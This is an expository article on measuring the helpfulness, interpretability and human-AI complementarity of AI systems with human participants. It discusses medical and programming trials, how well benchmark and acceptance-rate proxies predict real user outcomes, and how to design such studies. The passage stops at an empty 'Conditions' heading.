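# Measuring helpfulness, interpretability and complementarity of AI with human participants

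## What is being measured, and what makes a measurement direct

Evaluating an AI system with human participants means giving people the system, watching what they do with it and scoring the result. Most AI testing involves no users; researchers give a model a fixed set of questions (a benchmark) and score its answers. This suits properties the model has by itself, such as the share of examination questions it answers correctly. Human-centred properties exist only in relation to the people who use a system: whether it helps them, whether they can understand it, and whether they and the system do better together than either does alone. A benchmark score is at best indirect evidence of these properties.

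Testing a model alone can give a very different result from testing people who use it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written patient cases with either conventional digital resources or the same resources plus GPT-4, a large language model made by OpenAI. Raters who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored the diagnostic reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

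The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points between the two groups of physicians, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. A confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, so the trial's results are consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. It is unknown why the physicians gained so little. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have prompted the model badly, clung to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas, but the trial tested none of these explanations.

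Language models have helped other users a great deal on other cases. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 68 students, in which those with a language model named the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The participants, cases and scoring differ from those of Goh and colleagues, so the two trials cannot show which difference matters. They do show that any claim about whether a language model helps with diagnosis needs to specify the users and the cases.

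### Three properties

Helpfulness is the degree to which people do a task better, faster or more safely with a system than without it. For example, a system helps a physician if the physician reaches the right diagnosis more often when using it.

The usual starting point for interpretability is *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which defines it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". For example, after reading an explanation of a credit model, a loan officer can correctly predict which applications the model will reject.

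Complementarity means that a human and an AI together score higher than the better of the two alone. In *CentaurEval* (2025), a set of programming tasks for people working with AI, software developers alone passed 20% of the tasks, the AI alone passed none, and the two together passed 30%. Because the designers built the tasks so that an AI alone would score near zero, the result is evidence that complementarity can occur, but little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary programming. The physicians with GPT-4 showed no complementarity, since they scored 76%, well below the 92% that GPT-4 scored alone.

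"Interpretability" also has a second sense, which doesn't involve a user. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability research to produce falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims about a model, which researchers can check against the model itself. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, cover both senses. They ask how accurately the model predicts, how accurately an interpretation describes the model, and whether the interpretation is relevant to a human audience. An explanation can therefore describe a model accurately and still be useless to the person who receives it. One reason, according to Doshi-Velez and Kim, is that people have different amounts of time. A scientist may spend hours with an explanation, while a decision at the bedside has to be made quickly.

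Helpfulness, interpretability and complementarity cannot be measured from the model's outputs alone, because those outputs only show how well the AI performs by itself. Helpfulness also depends on how well people would have done without the system and on how they interpret and use its answers. The outputs themselves change when a person is involved, because users rephrase the benchmark's questions, ask for only part of what they need, or add mistaken assumptions.

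### Constructs, proxies and validity

Psychologists use "construct" for a property, such as intelligence or anxiety, that testers cannot observe directly and have to infer from what people do. Helpfulness and interpretability are also constructs. A proxy is a quantity that researchers measure in place of the property of interest because it is cheaper or faster to obtain. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the property it is named after.

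Researchers disagree about how far AI evaluation should borrow from psychological testing. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, in *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2025), recommend using psychometrics, the theory behind human testing, to estimate the latent traits that underlie a model's scores. The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) rejects tests made for people, but allows that new ones might build on psychometric methods for constructing and validating a test. On either view, a developer can't assume that a score measures what its label says. Ying, Collins and colleagues, in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), criticize current benchmarks for using simplified tasks that are "ecologically invalid", meaning too unlike the situations they stand for.

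Involving human participants does not make a measure valid. Their ratings can reflect how helpful a model seems rather than how much it helps. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) collected 1,015 records of people using four language models for five tasks, including crossword puzzles and metaphor writing. After the crosswords, users rated one model, TextDavinci, as significantly more helpful than the others. But it led to significantly more correct letters in only one of the five puzzles, and users did worse with it in another. Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook fluent, confident misinformation for help.

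Effort was difficult to measure for the metaphors. If a good assistant saves its user work, one can measure how much of the model's text the user changes, how long the user takes, or how many requests the user makes. TextDavinci did best on the number of edits, while Davinci, an older model, did best on time and requests. All three are reasonable proxies for effort, but which model did best depended on the proxy chosen.

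### Degrees of directness

Direct measurement means measuring the property in people who do the task, or a close version of it, with the system. Directness is a matter of degree. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three levels for evaluating explanations, and most later work builds on this scale.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher uses a formal feature, such as how few variables a model uses, as a proxy for how understandable the model is. Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay people, a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or say how the input would have to change to alter the output. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations in the real application. For example, doctors use the explanations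 to diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding baseline for this level, which is how much an explanation written by a human would have helped.

The same scale works for helpfulness if its middle level, human-grounded evaluation, is split in two, giving four degrees. Choosing the better of two explanations and using an explanation to predict an output both count as human-grounded, but the first only requires a judgment, while the second requires the person to succeed at something. That difference is large for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate human evaluation, in which someone only reads and rates a model's outputs, from interaction.

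| Degree | Doshi-Velez and Kim's level | Testing an explanation | Testing an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No humans | Functionally-grounded | Count the variables in the model | Score the model's own answers on a benchmark |
| Humans judging outputs | Human-grounded | People pick the clearer of two explanations | Raters pick the better of two responses |
| Humans on a simplified task | Human-grounded | Lay people predict the model's output | Crowd workers take a quiz with and without the assistant |
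| Intended users on the real task | Application-grounded | Doctors use explanations to catch errors in real cases | Doctors diagnose patients with and without the assistant |

A measurement is direct once people are doing the task. Studies often fall between two rows, because the people and the task can each be more or less realistic. Goh and colleagues tested the intended users but gave them written cases instead of patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) also tested intended users on written cases, asking 1,298 UK adults to respond to medical scenarios as though they were at home.

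The system under test can also be more or less like the one that people will use. Lee and colleagues point out that people always use a language model through a screen and software that decides what text reaches the model and how its answers appear. Changing the model, the screen or the software may change how helpful the system is. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) advises companies that better interfaces and workflows can materially improve outcomes without a change to the underlying model. The disappointing result of Goh and colleagues led to a further trial based on this premise. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) used a custom GPT-4 with instructions to support joint diagnostic reasoning.

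A less direct measurement is sometimes the better choice. Expert participants are scarce and expensive, and a simplified task lets the researcher control conditions, such as time pressure, that can't be controlled on a hospital ward. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. A researcher can show without participants that a method produces sparser models, but showing that it helps doctors requires doctors, or at least people on a closely related task. They consider the cheapest level, evaluation without participants, most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the formal feature tracks understanding. They also allow it when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

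### The case for testing people and AI together

Lee and colleagues extended this thinking from explanations to language models in general. They argued that standard benchmarks measure only the quality of the final output, as judged by a third party, and leave out the process, the user's own experience, and preferences such as enjoyment. In their quiz with 342 crowd workers, TextBabbage was the least accurate model on its own, yet people answering nutrition questions did best with its help. Lee and colleagues note that such reversals were a minority, and across all subjects the users of TextDavinci clearly did best. The models are also long out of date, but the reversals are enough to show that the ranking of models tested alone need not match the ranking of how well people do with them.

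Two position papers have since used the finding to argue for changing how AI is evaluated. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) calls for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together through a set interface and are scored on the joint result. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should make the performance of human–AI teams its main target. Both papers combine a claim about measurement with a claim about economics, which need separate support.

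Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that some properties of an AI system, such as interpretability and helpfulness, show only when a person is present. Kulveit and colleagues add the ability to ask clarifying questions, admit uncertainty in a useful way and adapt to what a partner knows, and they object that most benchmarks reward confident, definitive answers. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which maximising a model's accuracy could make the human–AI team worse off, because people found the more complex model harder to predict. A test of whether an AI system could help someone design a biological weapon is also essentially a test of a human–AI team, and Kulveit and colleagues think that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the danger.

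The economic claim that benchmarks steer AI development towards replacing people goes back to Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay named after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson argued that people whom AI augments keep the power to insist on a share of the value created, and that technologists, executives and policymakers currently have excess incentives to automate rather than augment. The position papers propose that researchers build substitutes for workers because they improve what benchmarks measure, and benchmarks measure how well an AI does human tasks unaided. The likely result, they argue, is lower wages and greater inequality. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project page for the centaur work, Haupt says that society is inflicting automation on itself unnecessarily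 in this way.

Every step in that argument is open to doubt. Automation does not affect all workers alike. Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite research in which computerisation reduced routine jobs while raising demand for abstract and service work. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) treats Brynjolfsson's argument as a question about skill premiums, the extra pay that particular skills earn, so the outcome depends on whose skills a machine replaces. The link from benchmarks to products is the least examined. Kulveit and colleagues concede that economic models usually explain the direction of technology by prices or policy, and seldom include leaderboards or benchmark design. Their claim that benchmarks can be used to influence the labour market is plausible but untested.

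The measurement claim does not depend on one's views about automation or about whether benchmarks influence wages. As long as physicians are using a model, a hospital manager who would gladly replace every diagnostician she could still cannot learn from its solo score how well they will do with it. She might even cite the trial by Goh and colleagues in favour of automation, since GPT-4 alone did better on those written cases than the physicians did with its help. A study that compares human alone, AI alone and team is as useful to her as to someone who hopes to keep the physicians.

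### Three tiers of evaluation

Kulveit and colleagues do not propose to give up testing models alone. Their example is the self-driving car, which certainly needs standalone tests, although it will share the road with human drivers and may hand control back to one. They divide the work into three tiers:

- standalone benchmarks, which are fast and cheap, for screening basic capabilities;
- surrogates of team evaluation, at moderate cost, for trying out designs quickly;
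- team evaluation with real participants, which is slow and expensive but necessary for full validity, for systems close to deployment and for setting a baseline in a new field.

The tiers are a plan for spending money and do not correspond exactly to degrees of directness. A surrogate in which a language model plays the person (a simulated user) may look like a team evaluation, but it remains a proxy because no human takes part. Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated users probably underrepresent people's biases, fatigue, emotions and variety. They would use them for screening and early iteration, but not in place of participants. They also insist that developers establish what a cheap signal measures before optimising a system against it. Doshi-Velez and Kim set much the same condition for formal proxies of interpretability. In both cases, somebody has to run a study with people before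 the cheaper measure can be trusted.

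## Deciding whether a proxy is good enough

A hospital choosing between two chatbots can rarely run a trial of each. Instead, it compares them on a proxy, such as scores on medical exam questions, and hopes that the higher scorer also helps patients more. A proxy is good enough for this purpose if differences between systems on the proxy predict the direction and size of their differences in the outcome.

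If two systems have the same price, the hospital only needs the proxy to predict which one is better for users. If the better one costs more, the hospital also needs to know how much better it is, to decide whether ten more points on the exam questions are worth paying for. Suppose ΔP is the difference between two systems on the proxy and ΔY is the difference in how well people do with them, both scored so that higher is better. The proxy predicts direction if ΔY is positive whenever ΔP is positive. It predicts size if ΔY is roughly b × ΔP, with b about the same for every pair of systems. If b is 0.5, a ten-point gain on the proxy means a five-point gain for users. If b shrinks as models improve, the proxy can still rank systems correctly even when further gains on it benefit users little.

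A proxy can be good if it tracks the outcome, even when the two values differ. Models might score 95% on exam questions while their users get 35% of their decisions right, and the exam would still be a good proxy if users of higher-scoring models consistently did better. A large gap between how models perform alone and how people perform with them is a reason to check the proxy, but not enough to reject it.

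### Evidence from only a few models

To check a proxy, researchers need to measure both the proxy and the outcome in people for several systems. Measuring the outcome costs more, so checks tend to rest on very few systems. Three systems can be ranked in six ways, so a proxy unrelated to the outcome will still rank them correctly one time in six.

Correlations have the same problem. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures follow a straight line. Researchers usually call it statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than one time in twenty. To pass that threshold, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 across three models, 0.88 across five, and 0.63 across ten. So a weak correlation across three models is poor evidence that a proxy is worthless.

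Recruiting more participants doesn't solve this, because it makes each model's outcome more precise without adding models. Adding models helps less if several come from the same developer and share training data. Newer models are usually better at nearly everything, so any two scores that rise over time will correlate across generations, even if improving one does nothing for the other. Finally, a strong correlation can depend on a single very weak model. That model's result doesn't help a buyer, who usually has to choose between strong models with similar scores.

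### Exam questions and simulated patients in a medical trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean and colleagues compared two popular proxies with the results of a trial. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

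The researchers then randomly assigned the 1,298 UK participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever sources they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants each worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if at least one condition they named was on the doctors' list.

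When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The paper's abstract describes both of the participants' results as no better than the control group's. For conditions, this understates the difference, because the control group did significantly better. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants using models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying them by 1.76 would raise a success rate of one third to about 47%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action.

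Part of the gap between the models' 94.9% and the participants' 34.5% may come from the scoring. It did not penalize wrong guesses, so a longer list was more likely to contain a correct condition. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models gave longer lists when the researchers asked them directly, they had an advantage unrelated to medical knowledge. The scoring cannot explain why the control group, which was scored the same way, did better than the people with models.

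#### Where the information was lost

To find out where the knowledge went missing, Bean and colleagues searched each conversation for the conditions that the model had mentioned.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
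| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Accuracy fell by 18 to 32 percentage points before the model had mentioned anything relevant, and by at least another 31 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then named, 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

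The researchers also read 30 transcripts in full, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed, and the participant supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant whose scenario involved gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully answer.

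The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a word that hardly mattered to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar terms, but it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. That detail matters medically, so the pair illustrates the effect of leaving it out as much as the model's inconsistency. Thirty transcripts are enough to find such problems but too few to estimate how common each one is.

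#### How well the two proxies did

For the first proxy, the researchers took 236 questions mentioning conditions relevant to the ten scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. Three models and ten scenarios gave 30 comparisons. The exam score was higher than the participants' score for identifying conditions in all 30, and higher than their score for choosing the course of action in 26. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' scores. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

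Some of those exam scores are based on very few questions, such as six for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage. With six questions, a single answer changes the score by about 17 percentage points, and noise that large can hide a real relationship.

The second proxy was a simulated patient played by GPT-4o, which read the scenario, talked to one of the three models and answered the same two questions as the human participants. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time. Both figures are higher than the human results, though not as high as the perfect score one might expect from two models talking to each other.

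The simulation was worse at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. For the course of action, the slopes relating human scores to simulated ones were between 0.20 and 0.33. A slope of 0.33 means that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, real people scored about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the slopes were zero or slightly negative. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did, whereas the human participants varied.

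These comparisons are across scenarios, so they address a slightly different question from the hospital's. They show that neither proxy could identify the medical problems on which a model's users would do badly. Three models are too few to show whether exam scores can rank models by how much they help. In the table, Llama 3 did best at naming conditions when it had the full scenario, while Command R+ did best in conversation, but the margins of error in conversation are wide enough that the order could easily change.

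#### Newer models

The participants used their models in the autumn of 2024. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's current models are significantly better at health questions, and cited internal data showing fewer mistakes. This may well be true, but the data measure the models' mistakes, and the trial had just shown that a model's knowledge may not reach its users. In the same article, Ethan Goh, first author of the trial of physicians with GPT-4, raised the separate problem that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented case.

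In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who co-authored the trial responds to the point about old models, arguing that studies of newer versions used for triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest the same problems remain. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) summarises one such study, of ChatGPT Health. In more than half of the emergencies, the product recommended a check-up within one or two days when the patient needed an emergency department. Its advice on borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when they included friends or relatives who played down the symptoms. These results are worrying, but they concern only the product's own advice. They can't show whether people would have followed that advice, or whether they would have done better without it.

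Two larger trials with members of the public used more recent systems, but neither fills the gap yet. Syfrah (2025), a site that republishes trial registrations, lists one that aimed to recruit 6,360 people in China. Participants used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine on 48 written cases. They answered before and after using their tool, so the design can separate what the tool added from what people already knew. The trial finished in July 2025, and the registration contains no results.

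The other is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an assistant designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the conversations with the assistants as more comprehensive, and the people who used the assistants were more likely to say they felt prepared. The participants were real users discussing their own health, which answers Goh's objection. But the outcomes were ratings and feelings, which don't establish that anyone had a better appointment. Every group also used an AI, so the trial cannot compare having a chatbot with having none.

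### Benchmarks and acceptance rates in programming

Some proxies do better than the medical ones. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether coding benchmarks predict how much a model helps programmers. The models are now outdated, but few studies have had users try so many models and recorded benchmarks, behaviour and results for each.

The researchers recruited 243 people, about 80% of them computer science students, and gave them 35 minutes to complete as many short Python tasks as they could. A control group of 39 worked without AI. The rest each used one of seven models. Three suggested code as the programmer typed (autocomplete), and four answered questions in a chat window. The models came in four types: CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. None could see the task description, so programmers had to explain what they wanted, as they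 would at work.

People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The average was 78 seconds shorter with GPT-3.5, 64 shorter with CodeLlama-34b and 60 shorter with GPT-4o, but 10 longer with CodeLlama-7b. Only the reduction with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. No model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed, which the researchers attributed to the short session.

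The benchmarks were fairly good at predicting which models would help users more. CodeLlama-7b had the lowest benchmark scores and its users completed the fewest tasks, while GPT-3.5 scored higher than both CodeLlama models and its users completed the most. The order was the same for chat and for autocomplete, which makes it less likely to be an accident of who took part, although it covers only three types of model. GPT-4o fits less well, since its users were no faster than those of GPT-3.5. But the researchers added GPT-4o later, after its release, so its users were not randomly assigned alongside the others.

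Larger benchmark gains did not always bring larger gains in speed. Among the chat models, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster than CodeLlama-34b's. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmark gains may stop bringing practical benefit past a certain point.

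That conclusion is plausible but less certain than the two figures suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the first speed-up runs from 2.8% to 38.7%, and for the second from −11.2% to 24.6%, where a negative number means slower. Dividing each speed-up by the benchmark gain gives the ratio b from the start of this section, which falls from about 1.2 for the first step to 0.1 for the second. But the confidence intervals give a range of 0.15 to 2.0 for the first step and −0.13 to 0.29 for the second. These ranges overlap, so the study can't rule out a constant ratio. With around 25 to 35 people per group, it could detect that a very weak model was worse, but it had little chance of measuring how much a strong one added.

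The benchmark also predicted less well for some tasks than for others. AI help cut the time people took to manipulate data by 26.3% and to edit existing code by 17.1%, but it increased the time they took on algorithmic problems by 11.4%. Most of the algorithmic problems came from HumanEval itself, so people gained least on the kind of problem the benchmark tests. One possible reason is that the researchers deliberately included some problems that GPT-3.5 could not solve alone.

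The study also recorded how often programmers accepted an autocomplete suggestion and how often they copied code from the chat. Companies can easily collect both measures from ordinary use. CodeLlama-34b scored lowest on both. Programmers accepted 5% of its suggestions, compared with 9% for CodeLlama-7b and 15% for GPT-3.5. They copied code from 27% of its chat messages, compared with 29% for CodeLlama-7b and 35% for GPT-3.5. A company relying on either measure would have chosen CodeLlama-7b over CodeLlama-34b, even though CodeLlama-7b saved its users no time.

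The two CodeLlama models did not differ significantly on either signal, so this is weaker evidence against acceptance rates than it sounds. GPT-3.5 came first on both signals and on speed. The study does show that acceptance can fall for reasons that barely affect productivity. More than half of the comments on CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete complained that it lacked context, for instance by suggesting code in the wrong programming language. In chat, CodeLlama-34b took about 10 seconds to reply, compared with 5 for the other models. Users disliked the wait, but it had no significant effect on their performance.

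### Why proxies fail

Exam questions leave out the user's part in a consultation, because they already contain the relevant facts in medical language and usually list possible answers. A patient has to work out which facts matter before a model can use them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls this difference the "preformulation gap". It proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects unsafe plans, instead of scoring only the final answer. Such a test would be closer to what went wrong in the transcripts, but someone would still have to show that users do well with the models that score well on it.

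Other proxies work for a time and then saturate. When every model scores close to the maximum, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and real improvements can't show up in the scores. The three medical models, for example, already scored between 90.8% and 99.2% at naming conditions from a full scenario. The benefit to users can also level off, even while benchmark scores can still rise. A programmer has to read the model's answer, adapt the code and test it, and there is a limit to how much a better model can shorten these steps. Harder questions fix a saturated benchmark, but if the benefit has levelled off, they only widen the gap between benchmark scores and what users gain.

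Acceptance rates have a different weakness because they record a momentary act. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted in the editor and then delete it, and they sometimes reject one by accident because they keep typing. Preference votes have a similar problem, since a rater chooses between two answers without having to use either. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, and those two models also saved users more time. Survival is no harder to measure than the acceptance rate, but its agreement with time saved comes from three models in one exploratory analysis, so it needs testing on others.

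The last cause is optimisation. According to Goodhart's law, a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it as a target. Some of this happens without anyone cheating. Suppose a developer builds many versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Each score is the sum of true helpfulness and an unrelated error, so the winner will probably be both helpful and lucky. If helpfulness and error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, on average only half of the winner's lead in score comes from true helpfulness.

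Training a model to raise the proxy can do more damage, because it can increase the proxy's error without improving helpfulness. Programmers in the RealHumanEval study were between 3 and 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion if they had asked for it. A developer could therefore raise the acceptance rate sharply by switching off all automatic suggestions, without making the suggested code any better. The acceptance rate would track quality reasonably well only as long as nobody changed when suggestions appeared.

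Mozannar and colleagues question acceptance as a measure of productivity, but in the same paper they suggest that developers could use the study's data to train models whose suggestions programmers are most likely to accept. They also suggest training models to make suggestions that stay in the code. That is a safer target, but a developer could still game it, for example by offering only short, obvious completions that nobody would bother to delete.

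### Accepting, limiting or rejecting a proxy

1. Write down the outcome, the users and the decision that depends on the proxy. Decide whether the order of the systems is enough, or whether the size of the difference matters too.

2. Look for causes of failure before collecting any data. Check whether a user takes part in the test, whether the best systems still differ by more than noise, how soon after the user's action the signal is recorded, and whether anyone has trained or selected a system to score well on it.

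3. Find or run a study that measures both the proxy and the outcome for several systems. Include some that are as close in ability as the ones you have to choose between. Five systems make a much harder test than three, because a worthless proxy will put five in the right order only one time in 120.

4. For each pair of systems, check the direction and divide the change in the outcome by the change in the proxy. Do the same with both ends of the confidence interval, because two ratios can look very different and still be compatible.

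5. Choose one of three verdicts:
   - **Accept** the proxy if it gets the direction right for nearly all pairs, including the close ones, and the ratio is stable. Use it only for similar systems, users and tasks.
   - **Limit** it to screening if it gets the direction right only when the gaps are large. HumanEval earned about this much in 2024: it could rule out a weak model, but choosing between the stronger ones took a study with programmers. Medical exam questions can at most rule out a model that lacks the knowledge, since a high score is no evidence that patients will benefit.
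   - **Reject** it if it gets the direction wrong about as often as right, or if a developer can raise it without helping anyone. The acceptance rate fails on the second count whenever the systems differ in how or when they show suggestions.

6. Repeat the check when a new generation of models arrives, when the interface or the users change, and as soon as developers begin to optimise for the proxy.

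## Designing a study with human participants

Checking a proxy, or doing without one, requires a study with people. On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, Haupt and Brynjolfsson list three components that the designer of a centaur evaluation must specify: the human (who takes part and what training they get), the interface (what the person and the model can each see and do), and the scoring rule. Transcripts of the interaction are optional, but they help explain why a team failed. The designer also has to choose the tasks, the conditions to compare, limits on time and computing, participants' pay, an analysis plan and a way to obtain consent.

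### Participants and training

Participants should resemble the people the conclusion is about. Crowd workers are quick to recruit and suit tasks that anyone can attempt, but a claim about professionals should be tested with professionals. In practice, researchers often recruit whoever is available. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had studied how access to a language model changes people's performance. These researchers' studies ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and recruited mainly through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but volunteers may gain more or less from an AI than people who would never have signed up.

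Participants' skill with a system determines whether a study measures what new users get from it or what practised users can. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published lessons from a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on basic molecular biology tasks. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. The models did not significantly improve success across the three core tasks together. But 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though images might have helped a model identify what was going wrong. METR therefore warns that such a trial may underestimate what more skilled users could do.

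If training was too short, scores in the AI group will still be rising at the end of the study, or hardly anyone will use some of the system's features. Researchers can ask participants about their AI experience beforehand to check whether experienced users gain more. A contest can let each developer bring its own trained users. This shows how well a user and a model can perform together at their best, but a high score may be due to the users rather than the model.

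### The interface

A plain chat window keeps conditions the same for every model, while a finished product shows what its users will get. *CentaurEval*, a set of programming tasks for people working with AI, used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot inside an editor participants already knew. This kept unfamiliar software from distorting the results, but it limited the study to the models Copilot offered, at their default settings. A custom interface avoids those limits but can itself distort the results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, reports that its voice, video and text interface was less refined than those of public chatbots and made some of the study's difficulties worse. Signs of a bad interface include failed requests, long pauses and people copying text into another tool.

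Companies also update their models while studies are running, so two participants in the same group may use different systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version. If that is impossible, the researcher can log the version used in each session and check whether scores jump on the day of an update.

### The task set

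Researchers can test human–AI teams on an existing benchmark or write new tasks for them. An existing benchmark takes less work and comes with scores for many models, but its questions may leave a person little to contribute. New tasks can be designed to need both the person and the AI, but they then don't represent ordinary work. In both cases, if the tasks are too easy or too hard, every condition gets nearly the same score.

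*CentaurEval* uses purpose-built tasks generated from 45 templates, each of which can produce many versions of a task. To make the tasks hard for AI, the designers added vague requirements, diagrams, misleading old code or business rules to ordinary programming problems. They kept a template only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most 1 of 20 versions, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 1 of 10 each. To make the tasks hard for people alone, they added tedious work, unfamiliar algorithms and time pressure, but they set no maximum pass rate for people.

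The participants were 45 students and recent graduates who regularly used AI coding assistants. Each did two tasks alone and two with Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4. The same model also attempted 450 versions by itself.

| Condition | Solutions that passed every test | 95% confidence interval | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% | 0.23% to 1.94% | 19.2% |
| AI alone, with a researcher fixing faults such as missing software | 2.89% | 1.70% to 4.88% | 30.1% |
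| Human alone | 18.9% | 12.1% to 28.2% | 33.5% |
| Team | 31.1% | 22.5% to 41.3% | 50.3% |

These figures cover all three professional tracks, not only software development. The overall uplift of 12.2 points is statistically significant (p = 0.007) under a sign test, which counts how many comparisons favour each side and ignores ties. That p-value matches a result of 13 comparisons in favour of the team and 2 against, so the evidence is thinner than 180 attempts might suggest. Uplift was largest on the hard tasks, where the pass rate rose from 6.7% to 23.3%, but those rates represent only 2 and 7 successes out of 30.

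The designers had discarded the templates that these models could solve, so any team that beat the human alone was almost certain to count as complementary. The result therefore shows only that complementarity is possible. The comparison between people with and without Copilot is more informative, because nobody chose templates based on its outcome. Even so, adding tedious work favours the team, because an AI does that work quickly.

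Some of the difficulty is also artificial. One "easy" task in *CentaurEval* is to count how many numbers up to a given limit have a binary form that reads the same in both directions. The designers made its description wordy so that a model would struggle to parse it. Participants rated the tasks 4.07 out of 5 for realism, but had little professional experience to judge by. The models date from July 2025, and *CentaurEval* acknowledges that later ones may solve some of the tasks without help, so anyone reusing the templates has to rerun the AI-alone condition first.

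### Conditions

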